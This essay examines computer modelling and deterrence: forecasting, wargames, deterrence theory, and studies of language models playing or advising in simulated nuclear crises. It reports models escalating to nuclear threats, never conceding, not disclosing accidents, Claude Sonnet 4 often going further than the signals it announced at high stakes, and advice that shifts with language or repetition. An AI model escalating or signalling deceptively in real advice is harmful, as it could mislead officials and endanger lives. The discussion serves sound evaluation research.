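Brandon Williams, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, told Congress that its laboratories' understanding of the nuclear stockpile "strengthens strategic deterrence" (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026). Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, made a fuller argument in his introduction to Gordon-Hagerty's *Deterrence and the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (2020). He argued that deterrence requires a rival to believe that the weapons will go on working and that it cannot win an arms race. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited thousands of Soviet warheads but not the industry to maintain them, and Ford thinks lacking that industry helped persuade them to give the weapons up.

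These are the programme's own managers and supporters, and Williams was asking for $910 million for simulation and computing alone. The evidence from rivals is thinner. In *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, Kulacki (2025) recalls a 2002 talk in Beijing by a scientist who had played a key part in China's nuclear tests. The scientist said the superpowers had wanted the test ban in order to lock in their advantage. China had carried out only 45 tests, with poorer instruments. The United States now accuses China of a secret test in June 2020. Rombach finds the seismic evidence suggestive but inconclusive, and thinks the most likely purpose would have been to get data for new warheads and for computer simulations.

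If that is right, Beijing took the American lead seriously enough to risk breaking a norm to narrow it. That would show that rivals notice the programme, but not that it deters them, and Rombach thinks the existing arsenals already deter them. A simulation is also a poor signal in a crisis, because no outsider can see its result. The Heritage Foundation's *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons* suggests that a president might order an explosive test to show how much was at stake.

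### Forecasting conflict

Conflict forecasters can't run experiments on diplomatic crises, so they work from records of earlier ones. Their statistical systems use counts of battles and protests, economic figures, types of government and newspaper text. ViEWS, which researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run, uses such data to make monthly forecasts of deaths from political violence, by country and by small squares on the map. Much of the apparent skill of these systems comes from the fact that a country at war this month will probably be at war next month. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting an outbreak in a country that has long been peaceful the "hard problem", and deterrence mostly needs forecasts of that kind.

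A language model can read the news and estimate the probability of events that are hard to capture in a table of data, such as whether two navies will exchange fire before March. Forecasters usually grade such estimates with the Brier score, the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying it is certain to happen.

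American intelligence agencies have paid for forecasting tournaments since 2010, and the people with the best records in them became known as superforecasters. On ForecastBench, a running test with questions about world events, superforecasters scored 0.096 in 2024 and the general public 0.121 (lower is better), according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). The best language model scored 0.122 when it could see the human crowd's forecast and 0.136 when it could not. A year later, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The paper also used a separate set of 322 questions, limited to events settled after the models' training data ended so that the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Language models have improved a good deal since then, so current systems can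 probably forecast at least this well.

#### What a warning is worth

A system that scores well on average across mixed questions may still be poor at warning of rare events. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a four-variable model that distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. But they had compared each outbreak with only a handful of stable cases, whereas in real life quiet months vastly outnumber crises.

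Suppose a crisis occurs in 1 per cent of months, and a model predicts 90 per cent of crises but raises false alarms in 5 per cent of quiet months. Over 2,000 months, it will predict 18 of the 20 crises and raise 99 false alarms in the 1,980 quiet months. Only 18 of its 117 warnings, about 15 per cent, will be right.

Such a warning is still useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 1 to 15 per cent. Without a warning, the risk is about 0.1 per cent. A 15 per cent risk justifies more satellite passes and perhaps a telephone call. It rarely justifies calling up reserves, which is expensive and may frighten the neighbour into the predicted crisis. For half the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent of quiet months.

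The Brier score can hide all this. Someone who knows nothing and answers "no crisis" every month scores 0.01 in this example, far better than the superforecasters did on their harder mixture of questions. A government that treats each of the model's warnings as a certainty scores about 0.05, which is five times worse. If it treats each warning as a 15 per cent chance, it scores 0.0086, slightly better than answering "no crisis" every month.

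A second opinion can help. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies ways of combining human and machine judgements, partly using forecasts by 111 people on 52 geopolitical questions. If an analyst and a model each had the error rates above and erred independently, about 77 per cent of the warnings they agreed on would be right, but requiring agreement would miss 19 per cent of crises instead of 10. In practice, both rely on much the same news, and one good deception may fool them both.

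### Computer-assisted wargames

Forecasts estimate how likely a crisis is, and planners use wargames to explore what to do in one. In computer-assisted wargames, people make the decisions and software calculates the consequences, such as how many missiles get through. Planners can also automate the players. In the 1980s RAND built a game in which programs played the Soviet and American leaderships, nicknamed Ivan and Sam. It had several versions of each because nobody knew which was most accurate. Language models can now play leaders too, with far fewer rules written in advance.

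Automation lets planners simulate the same war thousands of times, changing one thing at a time to learn which changes matter. If dispersing the missiles on the small state's cliffs makes the invasion less successful in nearly every version, the state should probably disperse them. If the invader wins only when it achieves surprise, the state should spend its money on warning. Many runs can also turn up an odd sequence of events that a few human players might never reach.

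Simulations cannot establish how likely a state is to win a war. If the invader succeeds in 60 per cent of runs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points after 100 runs and about one after 10,000. But that margin covers only random variation within the program. If the programmers assumed that air defences stop four missiles in five and they really stop two, another million runs will only make the wrong answer more precise. For a study published in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, and in most of the games the invasion failed with heavy losses on all sides. That result depended on Taiwan resisting and the United States joining in at once, which are the political choices a planner would most like to predict.

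Deterrence depends on the neighbour's own estimate of its chances of success, which the small state's computers do not produce either. To work out that estimate, the small state's analysts would need to know what the neighbour's planners assume about missiles and morale, and how much of the truth those planners dare to tell their leader.

### What makes rivals hard to model

Governments, unlike plutonium, can change their behaviour in response to being modelled. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states have private information about their own resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, since a state that looks readier to fight gets a better bargain. Suppose that half of all rivals are resolute, that resolute ones always issue threats, and that the others bluff half the time. After a threat, the chance that the rival means it is only two in three. More computing power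 cannot improve on that estimate if both kinds of rival leave the same evidence.

Rivals also adapt, and a government that knows which movements set off an alarm can repeat them until its rival stops reacting. In the spring of 1973 Egypt massed troops near the Suez Canal, Israel mobilised at considerable expense, and no war came. In October Egypt used a military exercise to cover preparations for a real attack, and Israeli intelligence thought war unlikely until almost the last moment. It had a model, known as "the concept", in which Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel.

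The most important events also offer very few cases to learn from. Matthew Kroenig's 2013 study of crises between nuclear-armed states found 20 between 1945 and 2001, none of which ended in nuclear war. Even if all 20 were independent and alike, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a risk as high as 14 per cent per crisis. Cuba in 1962 and Kargil in 1999 were plainly not alike. Researchers can get more data by including smaller disputes, but then they have to assume that leaders behave in a nuclear crisis as they do in a fishing dispute. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that many people mistakenly think "AI is an oracle that can tell you truth".

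### Classical and perfect deterrence theory

A program that advises a government during a crisis also needs a theory of how deterrence works, which scholars disagree about. Classical theorists often describe a crisis as the game of Chicken, in which each side likes winning best (4), then compromise (3), giving way (2) and war (1). Since giving way is better than war, a state that faces a determined challenge should back down, so its threat to fight is not believable. In his summary *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Frank Zagare objects that classical theory requires the same players to be rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

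Zagare and Marc Kilgour published their alternative, perfect deterrence theory, in 2000. In this theory, a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be the better choice when the time came. The name refers to perfectness, a standard of rationality that the economist Reinhard Selten defined in 1975. Zagare writes in a paper for the research company NSI (2023) that he does not claim the theory itself is perfect.

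The two theories can lead to opposite advice. Suppose that the small state's payoff is −30 if it loses the island and −25 if it fights a war. It would fight, so a neighbour that expects a war to leave it worse off does not invade. Now suppose both sides buy weapons that lower the payoff from war to −50. In classical theory, a more terrible war should make everyone more careful. In perfect deterrence theory, the small state would now rather lose the island than fight for it, and the neighbour knows this and invades. Classical theorists can answer that the small state should make it impossible for itself to back down, as Schelling advised. The two theories are also not sharply separate, because many later models in the classical tradition, including Fearon's model of audience costs, require threats to be rational to carry out.

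*Artificial Intelligence Applications to Deterrence* proposes settling such questions with laboratory experiments before anyone builds decision aids on either theory. Its main tool is the Mutual Deterrence Game, in which two players each choose whether to keep the status quo or challenge it. If only one challenges, the other decides whether to resist or concede. Experimenters can vary the payoffs, including the cost of conflict, and see whether people behave as either theory predicts. They would also measure the players' aversion to risk and how many steps ahead they reason, from considering only their own move to considering their opponent's reply or what their opponent expects them to do.

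The proposal includes a simulation in which a learning program played a game repeatedly and inferred its opponent's preferences, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes. This result is encouraging, but a real rival might behave misleadingly for years. The proposal warns that AI acting alone tends to escalate, and recommends that people and machines work together to revise assessments of the rival.

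Laboratory games can contradict accepted views about deterrence. Ford thought it well understood that a completely secret nuclear capability deters no one. In a game reported by Abbink (2019), players could buy weapons and use them to wipe out almost all of an opponent's future earnings, and deterrence was stronger when nobody could see the other side's stock. But the players knew that weapons were available, so the secrecy was only partial. They were also playing for modest sums of money, and a president who fears losing his country or his life may behave differently. Such experiments could still rule out a theory that fails even in simple conditions before a defence ministry builds it into software.

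### Whether modelling deters by itself

Stockpile stewardship comes closest to deterring by itself, because the weapons already exist and rivals need only believe that they still work. With forecasts and wargames, the neighbour may fear what the software lets the small state do, such as dispersing its missiles before an attack or threatening something the neighbour really values, rather than the software itself. Modelling therefore deters mainly by improving plans and signals, and only if someone acts on the results.

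Modelling can also make matters worse. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer program that compared Soviet power with American power, which it fixed at 100. According to a secret 1990 review by a presidential advisory board, the KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, and by 1984 the program's figure had fallen to 45. Officials in Washington knew too little about the program for it to deter them, but it may well have made waiting look more dangerous in Moscow.

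## Using language models as crisis players and advisers

The KGB's program reduced the balance of power to a single number, whereas a language model can play the rival leader in an imaginary crisis, announcing intentions and choosing moves, or advise officials on one's own side. As a player, it is useful only if it behaves roughly as human leaders do. An adviser doesn't need to act like a human leader, but its advice has to be good and should not change when an official asks the same question twice.

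### Experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations where a single model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the results. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation. All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the scenario began peacefully. Their nations built up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

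Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the results, and later work supports them. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful scenario with one small model. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, and nuclear strikes disappeared. That instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

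Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. But a hawkish official could just as easily add 50 words that push the models toward escalation. The score also measures only escalation, so a nation that gave in to every demand would do very well on it.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with a crisis scenario between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of a new AI weapon for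 automated targeting.

The researchers also described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference. The players' discussions still showed what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A planner would have learned little from these models about what a reckless leader would do or how a divided cabinet would decide.

### Payne's nuclear crises

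Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers competing for territory. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each model played every other model six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and forecast its opponent's next move. It then declared a signal, the action it said it would take, and separately chose its actual move. The 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. A signal therefore could not change the opponent's move on the same turn, but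 the opponent could compare it with the action afterwards and decide how far to trust the next one.

Payne also built in accidents on the nuclear rungs, which begin at 125 with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Whenever a model chose one of these rungs, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing its choice with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that its move was unintended.

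Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a fixed deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. In every game, a side that gained a five-point lead won at once.

In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight available concessions, which started with a symbolic gesture. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7 per cent of choices.

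Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 moves on the nuclear rungs. After moves at the level of actual nuclear use, they de-escalated 18 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 4 times out of 28 by another. Judging whether the nuclear moves had any effect would require comparing these figures with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

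GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against the other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. Against Claude alone, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one, so easier opponents do not explain the change. In one of those wins, Claude was about a point short of victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened nuclear strikes on Claude's cities and won.

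Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its moves on the lower rungs. Higher up, it usually went further than its signal, in 70 per cent of moves valued between 200 and 500 and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it when they rose. However, the scale exaggerates the contrast. Payne counted an action as a match if it fell within 50 points of the signal, and the lower rungs are close together. A model that announced artillery exchanges (60) and launched an all-out conventional war (100) was counted as matching its signal, while on most of the nuclear rungs a difference of one rung counted as a mismatch. Still, the scale does not explain why Claude nearly always went further than announced when it departed from its signals on those upper rungs.

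Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice, from a final warning (950) in one game and from a campaign of battlefield strikes (725) in the other.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The prompts invited models that had an accident to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

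### What the rules rewarded

Some of this behaviour follows from Payne's game design. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, so a side that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return. The briefings also gave the models reasons not to concede. One included a warning that allies would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down, and another included a warning that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The absence of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", would be more alarming if the game had rewarded compromise.

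The deadlines have roughly the effect that the earlier arithmetic predicts. For a side that is losing on the last turn, S, the value of not attacking, is the value of certain defeat. The expected cost, C, also falls almost to zero, because nuclear damage in this game mainly weakens a side's forces for later turns, and none remain. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason for using a nuclear weapon on the last turn of a contest over minerals: "there is no future turn to recover". A real leader would still have to face the consequences after the deadline.

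A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the accident rule. Accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and Payne counted them in each model's totals. His table therefore shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in 14 per cent of its games and Claude in none, though neither ever chose it. Claude reached exactly 850, the threat against cities, ten times. If each of those moves carried a 10 per cent risk of an accident, and jumps of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, each move had about a 7 per cent chance of leading to all-out war, since a jump of two or three rungs would have been enough. Claude would then have had only about an even chance of avoiding all-out war all ten times, so the difference between the two models in all-out wars may well be luck.

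Much of the publicity concerned a figure of 95 per cent, which accounts described differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats of nuclear strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as writing that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games. His paper gives 95 per cent both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with battlefield nuclear use. But it counts every move valued at 450 or more as use, including the threats at 850 and 950. One such move is enough for a game to count towards the 95 per cent, and the LessWrong post also points out that even the most aggressive model made them in no more than 11 per cent of its turns.

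### Asking the same question again

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a language model is more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models as advisers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences that made the danger sound greater, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

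In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

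The models often changed their answers, and all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times running only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). But on 24 per cent of escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. Two officials who asked DeepSeek the same question a minute apart might therefore have received different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

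A consistent model does not necessarily give safer advice. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

Changing the country that the models advised affected their answers more than making the danger sound worse. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that heightened the danger raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A good adviser would take such policies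 into account without assuming that North Korea must be reckless, but the benchmark cannot distinguish answers based on policy from answers based on that assumption.

A multiple-choice test leaves out much of what a good adviser does, such as suggesting that a president consult an ally, ask for better intelligence or make a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Without that option, some of those answers would have counted as refusals to cooperate.

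The language a prompt is written in can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha, a nuclear-armed nation, on the last move of a board game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

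When Alpha was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha could win only by launching, the rates were 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 53 per cent in English and 13 per cent in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but it recommended a launch in every run of the other two situations, in both languages.

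Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. With Alpha winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it was prompted in English and told to reason in English, in 37 per cent when prompted in English and told to reason in Japanese, and in 80 per cent when prompted in Japanese and told to reason in English. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so a seemingly harmless instruction about how to think can have a large effect.

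Models mentioned moral costs and civilian lives more often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Touchent suggests that this reflects memories of the 1945 bombings in Japanese texts about nuclear weapons, though only one of the 8,646 recorded explanations mentions Hiroshima. Another possible explanation is that the Claude model that translated the prompts introduced differences in tone. Using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches, because five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Other languages sometimes made launches more likely. When the sides were evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but did so in 30 per cent of Portuguese runs.

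### Evidence about theory and evidence about models

GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments, so its results show how much a model's behaviour depends on the test. The rows below count different things, but that doesn't explain such a large contrast.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | In 17% of games (moves valued at 450 or above) |
| Payne, with a deadline | In all games (moves valued at 450 or above) |
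| Touchent, last move against a defenceless rival | In 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, single question | In under 2% of escalation answers |

Neither "hawk" nor "dove" describes such a model well. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline can overcome, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. The experiments tested particular models under particular rules, and newer models have since replaced them all, so a government should not apply these percentages to a system it is thinking of buying. The results are more useful as a guide to what to test, since wording and deadlines had large effects.

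It is harder to learn about human crises from these games. Payne finds support in them for the theories of Schelling, Jervis and Kahn. Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear wargaming, reply in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data about models, whereas analysts use wargames to study human judgement. The models have also learned from the books whose theories they seem to confirm. Those books discuss threats at length but give much less space to how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments' public statements add to the problem, because a state that wants to deter has reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than it is. Models cannot learn from the doubts that leaders express in private if nobody publishes them.

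The scenarios also contained some of the theory that the results were said to support. In the games about a rising power, one side received a briefing that this was its moment to challenge the established order. Payne then counted the models' talk of acting before the opportunity passed as strong support for theories of preventive war. In one of these games, Claude cited the scenario itself as its reason.

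Another finding, that a crisis may escalate faster when each side believes the other's threats, rests on three games in which a model played itself, and those games fit no simple rule about credibility. Two copies of Claude that treated each other as highly credible reached the nuclear rungs on turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. But two copies of Gemini that did not treat each other as credible reached those rungs on turn 1, and two highly credible copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without either winning outright.

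The low success rate of nuclear threats is weaker evidence about deterrence than it appears, because the models were already fighting over territory and most threats aimed to make an opponent stop or withdraw. This is compellence, which Schelling expected to be harder than deterrence. Successful deterrence would look like the long game between the two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Even in that game, it is impossible to tell whether the copies deterred each other or would have held back anyway.

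The games can still help theorists trace the implications of an argument. When GPT-5.2 played without a deadline, it signalled restraint, and its opponents treated those signals as credible and took its territory. This is consistent with perfect deterrence theory, because they had no reason to expect GPT-5.2 to escalate rather than lose ground. The result also suggests having people play the same game with and without a deadline. If those who are losing also gamble near the end, researchers will have learned something about crises, and if not, that the models are poor substitutes for people.

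Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support human players. A model can draft scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and sort through hundreds of pages of notes after a game, all without having to behave as a president would.

### Testing a model before taking its advice

Suppose the small state's defence ministry wants a model to recommend responses when its neighbour's ships approach the island. The experiments suggest the following procedure.

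1. Test the complete system that officials will use, including its instructions, documents and settings. Repeat the test whenever any of these changes or the developer updates the model.

2. Write realistic cases, and let the model answer in its own words as well as choose from a list. The list should include asking for more information, talking privately to the neighbour and "none of these". Some cases should concern arms control or reassurance, because Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation in the benchmark but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

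3. Ask each question many times. If a model never recommends sinking a ship in 30 runs, its true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. It takes about 300 runs without a single such answer to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

4. Shuffle the options on every run and count answers by their meaning. In the benchmark the order made little difference to answers on escalation, but Llama picked whichever arms-control option came second 65 per cent of the time.

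5. Change one detail at a time. Swap the countries, translate the question, specify the language of the reasoning, and add or remove a deadline. Experts should decide beforehand which changes ought to affect the advice. A real deadline may justify a faster response, but translating the same facts into Japanese should not change what the navy does.

6. Play some cases over several turns, and include accidents. See whether the model recommends telling the neighbour that a shot was unintended, and whether it considers that the neighbour's shot may have been unintended too. Accidents should sometimes make an action milder, and the results should separate what the model chose from what the program did to its choice.

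7. Give the same cases to experienced people who have not seen the model's answers. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair sample would need many of them. The ministry needs to know that range of disagreement before it can call a model's advice unusual.

Testing 50 cases with five countries, two languages, three deadlines and 30 runs of each combination would produce 45,000 answers, about an eighth of the number in the benchmark. Experts could start with the cases where the advice changed most and those where it differed most from the human group's, and would not have to read every answer.

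For each case, the experts should judge whether the advised action would protect what the state cares about, how the neighbour would probably interpret it, and whether officials could reverse it if they had misread the situation. Agreement with people is not enough to pass, since people also misjudge crises. Nor is a low escalation score, since a model that always recommended giving way would score well and lose the island. The ministry should also run exercises in which only some officials see the model's advice, because even a model that passes every other test could make decisions worse if people trust it too much.

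## Making a threat or promise that a rival will believe

Suppose the small state decides, with or without a model's advice, to fight if its neighbour seizes an islet off its coast. Announcing the decision may achieve nothing, because a government that would never fight for the islet has just as much reason to say it will. A threat is easy to make, and the neighbour might believe it. Fearon described this bluffing problem, which keeps each side from trusting what the other says. Promises have the same weakness, since a state that intends to break a promise will make it just as readily.

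The small state therefore needs a costly signal, one that a bluffer would avoid. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that such a signal need not harm an honest sender. A government that means to fight loses nothing by promising its voters that it will. Yoder argues that this makes resolve easier to prove than friendly intentions, because even a friendly state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove it is friendly.

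Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by when the sender pays and whether the bill depends on what it does next:

| | Same cost whatever the sender does | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

Fearon described sunk costs and tied hands in 1997, and Quek later added the other two. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner proposed AI and computing examples of all four in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

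### Tying hands

Suppose keeping the islet is worth 50 to the small state and losing it without a fight is worth 0. War is worth 10 to a resolved government and −40 to an unresolved one, so the unresolved government would rather lose the islet than fight. If there is no penalty for making a threat and then backing down, the unresolved government gains from making one whenever there is any chance that the neighbour will yield. Both kinds of government therefore make the threat, and the neighbour learns nothing from it.

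Now suppose that the president makes the threat on television, and that backing down afterwards would cost 30 in votes and reputation. If the neighbour yields with probability r, bluffing is worth

50r − 30(1 − r)

to the unresolved government. This is positive if r is above 37.5 per cent, so the pledge makes bluffing riskier without ruling it out. A resolved government makes the pledge whatever r is, because even a war would leave it 10 better off.

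Suppose the neighbour would lose 50 by yielding and 80 in a war. It then yields only if it thinks refusing carries more than a 62.5 per cent chance of war. If half of all governments are resolved and everyone threatens, the chance is only 50 per cent, and the neighbour ignores every threat. If a government would lose 30 by backing down from a threat, the two sides can settle into a pattern in which unresolved governments bluff 60 per cent of the time. The neighbour then yields to 37.5 per cent of threats, so governments that mean what they threaten sometimes get their way, whereas before they never did.

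If the penalty for backing down is greater than 40, an unresolved government that has made the pledge will fight, because war is now the smaller loss. A neighbour that understands this yields to every pledge, including those from governments that would not have fought without one. But if the neighbour underestimates the penalty and lands its troops, an unresolved government ends up in a war that, without the pledge, it would have avoided by giving up the islet.

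The domestic backlash may be much weaker in practice. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that fear of such a backlash was crucial in any of them.

For AI, CSET suggested policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. Governments have used this kind of signal more than any other. For example, most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle together in November 2024. In CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), Daniels used Biden's executive order on AI to argue for clearer signals of this sort. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 and faced no obvious penalty. A rival judging whether an American AI pledge will last has to consider the next president as well as the current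 one.

### Sunk, instalment and reducible costs

A sunk cost is one the sender has paid and cannot recover. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the money is gone whether or not it defends the ally. Purely sunk costs are rare in military affairs. Mobilising troops is the usual example of a sunk cost, but it also improves the chance of winning and embarrasses a government that then sends the troops home.

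CSET's AI examples are rules for licensing and registering algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities. China has required providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms since 2023, and Britain opened a state institute for testing advanced models in November 2023. Both measures took money or effort, but they were mainly meant to control or understand the technology at home. A rival can learn little from them about what either country would do in a war.

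Instalment costs come due later, whatever the sender does in the meantime. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year, and a country that has committed to paying this seems likely to stay. But rivals may discount the signal, because the payments are far off and a later government might stop making them.

CSET's equivalents are ongoing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centres. Governments have done least in this area. American legislators proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips should report their location. This would help the United States find smuggled chips, but it would not give China any information about American data centres. No government is known to let a rival count the chips in its own data centres.

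With reducible costs, the sender spends money up front and recovers some of its value if it carries out the threat. Bomb shelters are expensive and nearly useless in peacetime, but they reduce the harm a war would do, so a government that builds them makes its threat to fight easier to carry out. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating families from the American base at Guantánamo, in Cuba. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement, along with news that American forces had gone on higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close. The hospital report was therefore at most part of the reason for his proposal.

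The AI example is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such investment. The investment is a weaker signal than a shelter, because a government that broke its promises about AI would still have the better-understood models.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

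| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more believable than a free one in every row except instalments, where the difference could have been due to chance. Low costs helped only when X could recover them. These results fit Fearon's guess that a half-hearted signal might reveal how little the sender was willing to pay. So a government that announces a token AI testing budget to impress a rival may do no better than if it had not mentioned money.

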